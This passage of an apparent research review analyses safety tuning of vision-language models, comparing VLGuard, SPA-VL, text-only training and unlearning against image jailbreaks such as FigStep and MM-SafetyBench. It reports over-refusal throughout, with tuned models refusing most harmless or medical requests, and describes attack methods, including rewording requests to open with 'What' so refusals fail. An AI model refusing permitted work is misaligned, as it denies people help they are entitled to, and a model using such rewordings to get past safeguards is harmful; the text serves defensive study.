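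The timing of the training may matter more than the type of data. SPA-VL training and post-hoc VLGuard both came after visual tuning, and both made models safer on text prompts. In data mixing, the model sees a few thousand safety examples among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones, which keep training it to answer. Lee and colleagues argue that the goals of safety tuning and visual tuning conflict. As evidence, they compared hidden states for harmful text questions before and after further training. The safety stage changed those states considerably, with cosine similarity falling to nearly 0.7 in the upper layers, while more training on conversations about images changed them little. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because a difference in the size of two changes doesn't show that they oppose each other.

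### Newer models and the price in over-refusal

Researchers have since tried VLGuard on models with stronger vision and more elaborate training than LLaVA. Image attacks again succeeded much less often, but over-refusal varied greatly.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, applied post-hoc tuning to Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. The success rate of FigStep attacks fell to zero for both. They also tested the models on MSSBench, which pairs an innocuous instruction with one image that makes it safe to follow and another that makes it dangerous. Before tuning, the models handled about 99% of the safe cases correctly and at most 5% of the dangerous ones. Afterwards, Qwen2-VL got 64.4% of the safe cases and 62.1% of the dangerous ones right, and InternVL2.5 got 63.3% and 60.3%.

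Ding and colleagues conclude that the tuned models do not recognise the danger and just refuse most images. Their figures support a milder conclusion. Qwen2-VL refused 62% of the dangerous cases and about 36% of the safe ones, whereas a model that refused at random would refuse both at the same rate. It seems to have learned something about which situations are dangerous, along with a strong tendency to refuse when in doubt.

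Part of that tendency depends on the mere presence of an image. The tuned Qwen2-VL refused 17.6% of the harmless MSSBench instructions when Ding and colleagues sent them as text alone, and 42.2% when they attached a plain white image. For InternVL2.5, the figures were 38.0% and 48.7%. A blank image had barely changed the refusals of three open models in the experiment by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, so the safety tuning probably causes this effect. It looks like the reverse of compliance bias, with the image now prompting the model to refuse.

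Ding and colleagues suspected that VLGuard's refusals, most of which open with an apology, were causing problems, so they replaced them with responses that first reason about why the request is unsafe. InternVL2.5's score then rose from 63.3% to 88.3% on safe cases but fell from 60.3% to 35.4% on dangerous ones. Because the gain and the loss are almost equal, the new responses seem to have made the model more likely to answer without making it better at distinguishing safe cases from dangerous ones. They did help preserve Qwen2-VL's ordinary ability. Its accuracy on a test with several images per question fell from 62.9% to 45.8% with the original VLGuard, but only to 61.8% with the new responses.

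Over-refusal was worst in *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used VLGuard as a baseline for its own method on a version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before it answers. The 4-billion-parameter model was already fairly safe, scoring around 90% on five safety measures. VLGuard raised those scores by only 0.5 to 8.2 points, but it raised refusals of harmless requests from 27.0% to 98.3% on MOSSBench, which tests for oversensitivity to images.

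Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, report much less over-refusal in the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B. Tuning on VLGuard lowered the model's attack success rate from 32.4% to 3.8% on FigStep, and from 45.3% to 28.5% on the attacks in SPA-VL's test set. The tuned model refused 9.0% of the questions in MM-Vet, a general test of visual ability. MM-Vet's questions are not designed to look suspicious, which probably explains much of the gap between this rate and Rong and colleagues' 98.3%, though the two groups also tuned different versions of the model. Even so, refusing one ordinary question in eleven would be a serious fault in a product.

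Over-refusal on this scale is avoidable. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on at most 300 refusals, mixed with at least 1,400 harmless examples and 1,548 examples of locating objects in pictures. Many of the harmless examples were the model's own correct answers to requests that resembled the harmful ones. Refusals of harmful questions about images rose from 78.0% to 92.9% on one test and from 45.7% to 79.9% on another, which covered a type of harm absent from the training data. On MOSSBench, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 15.3% to 24.7%.

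The same experiments also give a reason to expect refusals to stay within the format in which a model learned them. Some models can answer by marking a point or a box on the image instead of writing, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused harmful requests much less often when users asked for a box. When Shayegani and colleagues restricted the safety data to requests for written answers, refusals of written requests rose on two of three tests, but refusals of box requests fell on all three, in one case from 15.0% to zero. Safety data in the box format, by contrast, raised refusals in both formats, although refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests then reached 55.0%. This is only an analogy to Lee and colleagues' result, because the two formats here are kinds of output, not text and image inputs. But it makes that result less surprising, since here too refusals learned in one format failed to carry over to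 another.

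## Does mixed-in safety data teach the model what is harmful, or only that it may refuse?

A model tuned on VLGuard might learn which image requests are harmful, or it might already know this and learn only that it may refuse requests that include an image. If it only needs to learn that it may refuse, visual tuning cannot have erased its knowledge of harm, which would rule out one version of the forgetting account. Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish the two possibilities by removing the safety content from the safety data, first gradually and then completely.

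### VLGuard with parts removed

Wang and colleagues briefly tuned four released LLaVA models on altered versions of VLGuard, each mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's tuning data. In one version, random harmless pictures replaced the harmful ones. Another left out VLGuard's harmless instructions, so the same picture no longer appeared with both an answer and a refusal. Two more versions replaced the explanations in the refusals with either a stock sentence or an irrelevant reason.

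These changes made little difference to how often image attacks succeeded. Training on the complete VLGuard lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from over 96% to under 0.4% for all four models, and the rate never exceeded 2.8% after training on an altered version. On FigStep, the rate stayed at or very near zero, except that LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama 3 still answered 38.4% of the attacks after training with the swapped pictures.

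The swap affected that model's text refusals too. After training with the swapped pictures, it refused 83.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions, the same as before safety training, while the complete VLGuard raised the rate to 92.0%. The other three models' refusal rates were also 2.5 to 5.5 points lower with the swapped pictures than with the originals. Harmful pictures therefore seem to contribute something even to text refusals.

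Attack rates were so close to zero that the tests could hardly have detected any further benefit from good pictures or good explanations. All the versions also kept VLGuard's harmful written instructions, so none removed the safety content completely. The 5,000 ordinary examples still gave the model plenty of harmless requests with answers.

Harmless examples can matter a great deal when they resemble harmful ones. Shayegani and colleagues removed the harmless look-alikes from their training mix for Qwen3-VL-8B but kept the ordinary object-location examples. When users asked for a box around something, the model refused at least 99.8% of harmful requests, but it also refused every harmless request on a test of social bias. Wang and colleagues measured over-refusal on text questions and ordinary visual tasks, which might not have revealed this fault.

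### Refusals of harmless medical questions

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 questions from LLaVA-Med, a collection of conversations about medical images, and replaced each answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". The questions have nothing to do with safety and the refusals give no reason. If x is a picture with its question and r is the refusal sentence, training minimises

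−log p(r | x),

which makes the refusal more probable. The sentence had no full stop or end marker, so the tuned model could continue with a reason of its own. Wang and colleagues again added 5,000 ordinary examples. The table gives percentages before and after this training, with text questions from XSTest.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench attacks that succeeded | FigStep attacks that succeeded | Unsafe text questions refused | Safe text questions answered |
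|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.4 → 5.6 | 100.0 → 0.2 | 75.5 → 82.0 | 92.0 → 90.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97.8 → 1.8 | 99.8 → 0.0 | 84.5 → 90.5 | 90.0 → 90.4 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 93.5 → 3.6 | 99.6 → 3.2 | 41.5 → 67.0 | 95.2 → 89.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral 7B) | 99.9 → 2.6 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 58.5 → 65.5 | 94.8 → 91.2 |

Training the models to refuse harmless medical questions protected them against image attacks almost as well as VLGuard did. It protected them much less against unsafe text questions. The smaller LLaVA refused 82.0% of these after this training, compared with 96.5% after VLGuard.

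Refusals made up 28.6% of the training data, so a model that refused at that rate regardless of the request would still have answered about 70% of the attacks. The smaller LLaVA answered almost none. Indiscriminate refusals would also have lowered its accuracy, but its accuracy changed by at most about two points on ScienceQA, a test of school science, and rose slightly on VizWizQA, which uses photographs taken by blind people. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and attribute its earlier failures to compliance bias.

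Yi-VL fits the argument less well. Its accuracy on VizWizQA fell by 18 points, about what we would expect if the model refused indiscriminately, but on ScienceQA it rose by 3. Wang and colleagues suspect that their ordinary examples did not match Yi-VL's own training data, which is not public.

However, Yi-VL also provides some of the best evidence that the new refusals were selective. After the model was trained on refusals of medical questions with pictures, its refusal rate on XSTest rose by 25.5 points for unsafe questions but only 6 points for safe ones. XSTest has no pictures, so their appearance cannot explain the difference. The model must have responded to something in the questions' wording or meaning that it already associated with danger.

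### Do the refusals track harm or something else?

The argument from proportions compares a model that recognises harm with one that refuses at random, but a model could also refuse selectively because of some feature unrelated to harm. The ordinary examples came from data LLaVA had already trained on, while the medical images came from elsewhere. A rule such as "refuse when the picture or request looks unusual" would fit both sets. It would also defeat many attacks, such as FigStep, whose pictures of printed lists don't look like ordinary photographs.

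Wang and colleagues ran a relevant test, though they designed it to measure over-refusal. They gave the smaller LLaVA 1,000 requests from each of three ordinary datasets. It answered 99.9% of those from the dataset that had supplied the ordinary training examples and 98.7% of those from LLaVA's original instruction data. It answered only 88.4% of those from MMInstruct, a separately built dataset, compared with 99.0% after VLGuard tuning. The larger LLaVA answered 85.9% of the MMInstruct requests.

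Their explanation is that LLaVA-Med contains many requests to describe an image, so the model learned to refuse similar requests. These refusals had nothing to do with harm, whether the kind of request or the unfamiliar data triggered them. But the model refused MMInstruct requests much less often than attacks, so resemblance to the medical examples could explain the whole result only if the attacks resembled those examples far more than MMInstruct did.

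For some attacks, the models clearly refuse because of the subject and not because they recognize harm. One MM-SafetyBench prompt asks for the cause of the symptoms named in the picture, "persistent headache and fever", and one FigStep picture is headed as a list of signs of arthritis. Both LLaVA models refused both requests after the medical training. The benchmarks count these refusals as successes, but the requests are nearly harmless, and the models had just learned to refuse medical questions.

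MM-SafetyBench also includes questions about health, finance and government decisions. When Wang and colleagues scored the untuned LLaVA's replies to these questions with Llama Guard, it did not classify them as harmful. The tuned model answered only 5.6% of the whole benchmark, so it must have refused most of these questions too. A model that refused requests because they were harmful should have answered more of them. The near-perfect attack scores are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A better test would put harmless content in the same format, such as a FigStep picture headed "Ways to bake bread", but the experiment had no such control.

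A supplementary experiment comes closer to isolating the role of appearance. Wang and colleagues took both the questions to be refused and the ordinary examples from LLaVA's own tuning data, so the two sets did not differ in appearance or subject. Attacks still succeeded less often as the number of refusals increased, but more often than with medical refusals. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell by about 15%, as the argument from proportions predicts for a model that refuses blindly. Some of the selectivity in the main experiment therefore probably came from the contrast between medical and ordinary data. Because attacks still became less successful, the model may also have learned to recognize harm.

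After the medical training, LLaVA often gave sensible reasons for refusing, such as that developing chemical weapons is illegal. This shows that it could identify the subject once it had begun to refuse, but not that the subject made it refuse. It also gave a serious-sounding reason for refusing the headache question, which it described as a violation of "ethical and professional boundaries".

### How much refusal data does a model need?

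If visual tuning only makes the model too compliant and leaves its judgement of harm intact, a modest number of refusals during tuning should prevent the safety loss. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating LLaVA's full visual instruction tuning from the original Vicuna backbone, with harmless medical refusals equal to 2% or 5% of the data.

The attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 96.4% to 58.9% with 2% added refusals and to 60.1% with 5%. On FigStep it hardly changed, at 99.4% and 99.8%. Text safety didn't improve much either. The model refused 75.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions without added refusals, 77.0% with 2% and 73.0% with 5%.

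The MM-SafetyBench result still suggests that the model refused selectively, because a model that copied the 2% refusal rate in its training data would have answered about 98% of the attacks. But adding more refusals did not help, and the total number cannot have been the limit, since 2% is about 13,000 examples, over six times as many as in the short tuning stage that had worked well. Wang and colleagues infer that refusals without safety content work only when they make up a large share of the data. Full tuning, with hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples for comparison, may instead have taught the model a more precise rule about which medical questions to refuse.

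VLGuard's safety data made up only 0.3% of Zong and colleagues' tuning mix, yet it stopped FigStep attacks completely. Harmless refusals had no useful effect on FigStep, even at more than fifteen times that share. The two experiments differ in other ways, but this contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety data only teaches the model that it may refuse. At the least, harmful examples help it learn when to refuse.

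In one run, Shayegani and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on just 20 refusals, all of harmful questions that asked for written answers. Its refusals of harmful questions about physical danger involving robots, a subject absent from the training data, rose from 45.7% to 63.4%. Twenty examples can hardly have taught the model a new kind of harm, so it must have drawn on knowledge it already had. Some of the rise may have come from the model refusing more in general, since its refusals of harmless requests on MOSSBench also rose, from 15.3% to 27.3%.

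### The image as a learned cue

Compliance bias also predicts that even a blank image will make models without any safety tuning less cautious. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found this effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model on which Wang and colleagues obtained their clearest results. A blank image weakened its refusals by 39 points. But the unfamiliar-input account predicts the same effect, because a blank image also shifts the hidden states.

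Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without any images. The model refused 14% of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions. It refused 24% when instructed to respond to the text of the request, and 40% when the instruction also mentioned "any file attached", although there was no file. Changing "file" to "image" made no real difference. There was no image to displace the hidden states, so the suggestion of an attachment can act as a cue by itself. This cue made the model more cautious, which is the opposite of compliance bias, but the result makes a learned response to attachments more plausible.

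Unlike LLaVA, Qwen3-VL-8B became more cautious with a blank image. Its refusal rate on harmless questions that sound sensitive rose by about 30 points in each of three runs. Two earlier Qwen models showed no significant change. Compliance bias is therefore a reasonable explanation for LLaVA and perhaps for Pixtral-12B, which also became less safe with a blank image, but these Qwen models show little sign of it. The medical-refusal experiment used only older models, so its result may not apply to newer ones.

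A model can also write out a reason to refuse and then comply. Shayegani and colleagues asked VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, to draw boxes around people in pictures on the basis of stereotypes. Its reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of cases, but it marked someone in more than 99%. The request for a box, rather than the presence of a picture, seems to have triggered the compliance, because the same model refused 86.1% of the requests when they called for a written answer. The failure still fits compliance bias, in which the model recognises the problem but does not act on it.

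### Refusals tied to wording

VLGuard's harmful instructions may teach a model about harm, but they also have a distinctive style. Chen and colleagues counted the first words of the dataset's instructions and found that "What" opens over 80% of the harmless ones, while "Share" opens only harmful ones. They then rephrased test requests so that harmful ones began with "What" and harmless ones with "Share". If tuning had taught the model to judge content, the new wording should have mattered little.

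The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's test images, as percentages of requests.

| Version of the model | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, "What" | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Harmless requests refused, "Share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
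| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

The "What" figures exaggerate the weakness, because the attacker had three attempts at each request and needed only one harmful answer. With a single attempt, the model with VLGuard mixed in gave harmful answers to 24.7% of the requests and still refused 70.1%, so it can't be relying only on the first word to detect harmful requests. The "Share" figures, however, come from a single attempt. That one word made the tuned model refuse nearly every harmless request but had no effect on the untuned model.

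Two further checks support the explanation. Rephrasing harmful requests without using "What" had little effect, so rewording alone was not responsible. When Chen and colleagues replaced only the first word with a blank placeholder, the probability of refusal rose sharply for requests that began with "What" and fell for those that began with "Share".

The trigger words also change with the training data. In SPA-VL, "what" is common in both harmful and harmless questions, and preference training favours refusing the harmful ones. For a model trained on SPA-VL, starting harmless questions with "What" raised refusals from about 39% to 79%, while starting harmful requests with "Please", which is rare in that dataset, helped them succeed. "What" made this model more cautious but another tuned model less cautious, which is strong evidence that the association comes from the safety data rather than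 the backbone.

This finding also weakens the conclusions from Wang and colleagues' altered versions of VLGuard. They changed the pictures, contrasts and explanations but not the harmful instructions, so any shortcut based on wording remained in every version. But such a shortcut cannot explain all the refusals, because VLGuard-tuned models consistently refuse FigStep's standard prompt, which begins "The image shows a list". VLGuard's wording also cannot explain the results of the medical training, which used none of it.

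Rong and colleagues report a possible visual counterpart. After they tuned Qwen3-VL on VLGuard, it refused almost every harmless request on MOSSBench. Yet its safety score on SIUO, where the danger lies in the combination of picture and question, rose only half a point, to 90.4 out of 100. A model that refused what looked alarming and missed subtler dangers would produce this pattern. The case is extreme, because Rong and colleagues mention no ordinary examples in the training mix, and the tuned model's ScienceQA score fell from 85.9% to 7.2%. They attribute the drop partly to replies that no longer followed the required format.

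### Unlearning as an alternative to refusals

To avoid linking particular words to refusals, Chen and colleagues trained models without refusals as targets for harmful requests. They used two methods of machine unlearning, which tries to remove unwanted knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats harmful examples as outputs to avoid and makes them less probable than they were under the original model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's hidden states for harmful requests and answers. It minimises the average of

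‖M(x) − c · v‖²,

where M(x) is the hidden state for a harmful example x in an early layer, v is a random vector and c sets its length. Both methods add terms that preserve the model's behaviour on harmless examples.

Unlearning made the model much less sensitive to the opening words and lowered its accuracy on four ordinary visual tests by at most about two points. Chen and colleagues report that it outperformed VLGuard tuning by up to 60 points on reworded attacks and up to 84 points on unnecessary refusals.

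But the unlearned models became safe without recovering the backbone's refusals. The RMU model refused only 4.8% of the original harmful requests, slightly fewer than the untuned LLaVA's 5.7%, and gave irrelevant replies to another 94.0%. The phrase-matching method that Wang and colleagues used would count these irrelevant replies as successful attacks and give the model an attack success rate of about 95%, not 1.3%. Because RMU prevents harmful answers without restoring refusals, its success gives no evidence about whether the model had forgotten how to refuse.

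### Consequences for the forgetting account

The medical refusals contain no information about fraud, weapons or hate speech. If visual tuning had erased the model's knowledge that such things are harmful, training on these refusals could not have restored it. So to the extent that the new refusals track harm, that knowledge must have survived. The image benchmarks alone can't show how closely the refusals track harm, because the attacks look unusual and some concern medicine. The selective rise in Yi-VL's refusals of text is better evidence that at least some of the knowledge survived.

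Forgetting could still have affected behaviour if visual tuning weakened whatever links recognising harm to refusing. Practice in refusing almost anything might then strengthen that link again. For requests with images, this version of the forgetting account is almost indistinguishable from compliance bias, and the medical experiment cannot show which is right.

The results on text are more compatible with a loss of safety knowledge. Vicuna refused 90.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions in Zong and colleagues' tests, while Wang and colleagues measured 75.5% for the LLaVA built on it and 82.0% after the medical refusals were added. If figures from the two papers are comparable, the medical refusals recovered less than half of the loss. VLGuard's refusals raised the rate to 96.5% even though they also all came with pictures, so the pictures alone don't explain the shortfall. Safety content therefore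 helped on text where harmless refusals largely failed, either by restoring something that visual tuning had removed or by teaching the model something its backbone had never learned.

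## Does repairing text safety also repair image safety?

Every example in VLGuard contains an image, so its success might come from restoring forgotten refusals or from practice with images. Text-only safety training helps separate these explanations because it gives the model no practice with images. If forgetting is the cause, repairing refusals in text should also make the model safer on images. This happened in some experiments, but in others image safety barely improved.

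### Text repairs that barely reach images

Zong and colleagues briefly fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on an existing text-only safety dataset, plus 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own tuning data. Afterwards the model answered none of the plain AdvBench instructions and 8.9% of those with the "Absolutely" suffix. The original Vicuna backbone had answered far more of the suffixed instructions, so on this test the model's text safety was better than before visual tuning.

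Yet the model answered 87.0% of FigStep attacks, down from 90.4%, and 85.1% of harmful instructions about safe images, down from 87.5%. The rate for requests with harmful images fell more, from 72.6% to 56.6%. The result for safe images is surprising because the harmful instruction is in the typed text, where the new training should have helped most. But many of these instructions refer to the picture, and they may be less blatant than AdvBench's.

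The training mix may have contributed to this failure, so the result is only tentative evidence that restoring text safety is not enough and that forgetting cannot be the whole cause. None of the refusal examples included an image, while most of the ordinary examples did, and those always had answers. A model could fit both sets by learning to refuse harmful text and to answer anything with an image. The extra stage may therefore have strengthened compliance bias while it repaired text safety.

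That explanation does not apply to Lee and colleagues' preference training, which used only text. They trained the Tulu 2 vision model on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. The attack success rate fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on images. The rate fell from 94.8% to 87.6% on FigStep and stayed at 91.0% on SIUO. With the Vicuna-based model, the text rate fell from 58.7% to 47.7% and the image rate from 97.3% to 89.9%.

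However, this is a weak test of the forgetting account, because the text repair was weak. Vicuna's text rate was 11.6% before visual tuning, so the preference training undid less than a quarter of the loss. SPA-VL, whose examples include images, lowered Tulu 2's text rate to 19.5%, so SafeRLHF was less effective even on text. A stronger text repair might have improved image safety more.

Freezing the backbone's "safety layers" during visual tuning is a cleaner test in one respect, because it adds no safety examples and can only preserve what the backbone already does. In Lee and colleagues' Llama 2 run, freezing layers 6 to 14 helped about three times as much on text as on images. Vicuna showed a similar pattern, with the text rate falling from 58.7% to 47.6% and the image rate from 97.3% to 93.7%. They attribute this to the original backbone's safety knowledge being mostly about text.

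The results of both interventions suggest that preserving or restoring some text safety does little for image safety. These results may understate the effect, because a model that answers 97% of attacks could move considerably closer to refusing and still answer most of them.

### Unlearning harmful text

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, obtained much better results with no images in training at all. They reasoned that all inputs eventually pass through the backbone, so a backbone that has learned not to produce harmful text should be safer whatever the input. Their method leaves the image encoder and connector unchanged and trains small add-on matrices in the backbone to minimise

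L = −0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep.

L_harm is the standard training loss for a harmful answer to a harmful request. It is small when the model assigns that answer a high probability, so the minus sign makes training lower that probability. L_refuse is the loss for a refusal of the same request. Reducing it makes the refusal more probable, which is ordinary refusal training even though the method is called unlearning. L_keep measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have moved from those of the original model, so reducing it discourages changes elsewhere.

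The harmful requests came from SafeRLHF and the ordinary prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained the model on image attacks, either with refusals alone or with the full unlearning objective. The table shows the percentage of replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B that Llama Guard classified as harmful. Jailbreak in Pieces combines a vague typed request with a picture of something harmful, and JailBreakV collects many kinds of attack.

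| Training | SafeRLHF test, text only | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlearning on FigStep images | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Refusals of FigStep images | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Refusals of JailBreakV images | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Text unlearning worked about as well on LLaVA-NeXT, lowering the attack success rate on Jailbreak in Pieces from 54.9% to 2.1%. It barely changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures, which went from 68.2% to 68.5%. Human raters judged that FigStep attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 5.7% of the time after text unlearning, down from 53.8%, but the sample was small. Each rater judged only 252 replies across all the versions and tests.

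When both methods used the same FigStep images, unlearning clearly worked better than refusal training. Chakraborty and colleagues think that refusal training makes a model memorise particular prompts, while unlearning teaches it to avoid harmful content wherever it arises. But training on refusals of the more varied JailBreakV attacks worked almost as well as text unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces, so the range of harmful examples may matter as much as the method. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on text refusals, which would show how much the unlearning term contributed.

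One example reply suggests how text training could help with an image. Given a FigStep picture, the unlearned model copied out the harmful title, then refused to continue. Once the title is in the reply, the model can react to it as text, even if the picture itself triggered no safety response. Stronger text safety might therefore make up for a failure to respond to the image, so a successful text remedy does not establish that forgetting caused the original problem.

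A later replication raises doubts about the method's side effects. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same objective to LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that more than 99% of the model's replies were safe on two image safety tests. But the model scored zero on the general visual tests MME and MM-Vet because it produced repetitive output. Such output is harmless whether or not the model has learned to be safe, so the high safety rates are not evidence that it has. The difference from the original result might come from the training set-up, since Hu and colleagues updated all the backbone's weights. A different unlearning method, based on NPO with added safe replies, achieved safety rates of 92% and 99% on the same two safety tests without destroying the model's abilities.

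### Visual leakage

Hu and colleagues wanted to know why training without images could make a model safe on image tests. Their answer is "visual leakage", in which the typed text already reveals the harm in the picture. Suppose a picture shows a gambling scene and the user asks for help with an online gambling site. A model can refuse such a request without looking at the picture. If J is a judge that labels an input safe or unsafe, an unsafe pair of text T and image I leaks when

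J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe.

They measured leakage in four test sets, using a version of Llama Guard that accepts images. On SafeBench, the 500 requests behind FigStep, it labelled 54.8% of the image-text pairs unsafe. For 54.4% of the pairs, it also labelled the text alone unsafe. The figures for VLSafe were 91.4% and 91.1%. The gap between the two figures was below one percentage point in all four sets.

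These numbers probably overstate the leakage somewhat. A judge that makes little use of images would give nearly the same verdict with and without them, and this one failed to flag 45% of SafeBench, where every request is harmful. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap rose to as much as 5 points. Even so, most pairs that either judge flagged could be recognised from the text alone.

To remove the leakage, Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions about pictures to sound innocuous. In one pair, the picture shows drugs and syringes, while the text mentions only getting fast results with "this equipment". They then filtered the pairs with GPT-4o and checked them by hand.

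They compared training on text with training on images. The text set had 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, to match the size of VLGuard. They also trained on SPA-VL's preference data with and without its images. The table gives the percentage of safe replies. Llama Guard judged the first two tests, and GPT-4o judged VLSBench, where both refusals and warnings counted as safe.

| Model and training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
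|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untuned | 50.6 | 25.3 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text refusals | 96.4 | 99.6 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard | 99.2 | 96.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SPA-VL without pictures | 90.6 | 98.0 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SPA-VL with pictures | 96.6 | 99.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untuned | 87.2 | 77.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text refusals | 98.8 | 99.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, VLGuard | 100.0 | 99.2 | 78.4 |

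On the older tests, text-only training was nearly as good as training with images. The SPA-VL comparison is especially useful because it removes the pictures but keeps the same questions and answers. Without the pictures, the improvement was at most 6 points smaller on the leaky tests, but on VLSBench it fell from about 20 points to 7.

Hu and colleagues conclude that text training is enough where the text reveals the harm in the image, and that training with images is preferable elsewhere. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) also warns that text-only defences can appear to match multimodal ones when the test text leaks this information. But the Qwen2-VL results don't fit a sharp division. Training on text refusals alone, without any harmful pictures, raised the model's VLSBench score by 54 points, compared with 65 for VLGuard.

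High scores on leaky tests show that a model can still react to harmful typed text when a picture is present. But they provide little evidence about whether the backbone can react to harm in the picture itself, the ability that matters for most image attacks.

### Why the results on FigStep conflict

FigStep should be a better test of whether text safety carries over, because it puts the harmful words in the picture. But researchers haven't all used it the same way. Ding and colleagues paired every picture with the same innocuous instruction to fill in a list. Hu and colleagues found the typed text harmful in over half of their SafeBench pairs, so they must have used different prompts.

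The prompts seem to make a large difference. Ding and colleagues tested the same text-trained Qwen2-VL weights that Hu and colleagues had used and released, and both groups judged the replies with the same version of Llama Guard. Yet the model gave harmful replies to 1.2% of the SafeBench requests in one paper and 18.8% in the other. The most likely reason is that the harm was often visible in the typed text in the paper with the lower rate, but only in the picture in the paper with the higher rate.

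Text training stopped most FigStep attacks in some experiments and hardly any in others. Leakage cannot explain this difference, because the harmful words were only in the picture in all of these experiments.

| Source | Model | Text-only remedy | Images during training | FigStep attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Refusals | Ordinary pictures with answers | 90.4 → 87.0 |
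| Lee and colleagues | Tulu 2 with vision | Preference training | None | 94.8 → 87.6 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unlearning | None | 53.8 → 5.7 |
| Ding and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Refusals | Black image | 50.0 → 3.6 |
| Ding and colleagues | InternVL2.5-8B | Refusals | Black image | 38.8 → 30.6 |

The scoring method explains part of the conflict. Zong and colleagues counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, while human raters considered only about half of the untuned LLaVA's replies to FigStep harmful. Some of the replies in the 87.0% may therefore have been useless or harmless. But VLGuard brought the rate to zero by the same measure, so the text-trained model was refusing far less often than it could have.

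The images in the training data are probably more important. Ding and colleagues attached an all-black image to every text example, and report that Hu and colleagues did the same. The black image appeared with both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so its presence didn't indicate which response was right. In Zong and colleagues' training mix, by contrast, the right response to an example with an image was nearly always to answer.

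The black image makes the "text-only" label somewhat misleading. Training with it teaches the model to refuse harmful text while an image is present, which is what the model would need to learn if its problem were compliance bias. It also exposes the model to some of the displacement that any image causes. The recipe's success therefore fits all three accounts and is not specific evidence of forgetting.

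Chakraborty and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because they left the image input empty. It shows that, at least in LLaVA, changing the backbone's response to harmful text can greatly improve its response to harmful images. It does not show that the change restored lost safety, because training may have made the backbone much more cautious than it originally was. Extra caution could make up for an image signal too weak to trigger the normal level of refusal.

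Preference training may have failed to repair image safety in Lee and colleagues' experiment because it had only a weak effect on text safety. It left the rate of successful attacks at 40.9% on their harder text tests, while unlearning cut the rate from 46.2% to 1.9% on SafeRLHF's own test requests, as judged by human raters. Both results would follow if image safety improves only when text safety is strong. This remains a guess, because the two groups used different models and tests.

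InternVL2.5 fits this pattern less well. It was trained with the same kind of refusals and black images as LLaVA-1.5-13B, but its FigStep rate fell by only 8 points. The training clearly affected its behaviour with images, because its rate fell from 15.6% to 2.5% on MM-SafetyBench and from 18.6% to 6.4% on JailBreakV. Its refusals of harmless image requests on MOSSBench also rose, from 5.7% to 26.7%. Ding and colleagues report no text-only safety test, so it is unclear whether InternVL2.5 lacked text safety before this training. If it was already safe on text, the text training had little to restore, and the remaining FigStep failures would point to a problem with harmful words inside pictures.

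A controlled experiment could settle much of this by giving one model the same text refusals under three conditions (with ordinary pictures and answers, with black images, and with no images) and running the same FigStep test in each.

### Dangers that only the picture reveals

Text training helps least when the text and the picture each look harmless and the danger comes from their combination. On the dangerous cases in MSSBench, LLaVA-1.5-13B responded correctly 2.7% of the time before text training and 3.3% afterwards. Qwen2-VL went from 5.0% to 3.8%, and InternVL2.5 from 3.0% to 1.0%. InternVL2.5's share of safe replies on SIUO also fell, from 24.9% to 20.6%. When Ding and colleagues instead trained the model on VLGuard with responses that explain the danger, that share rose to 64.2%.

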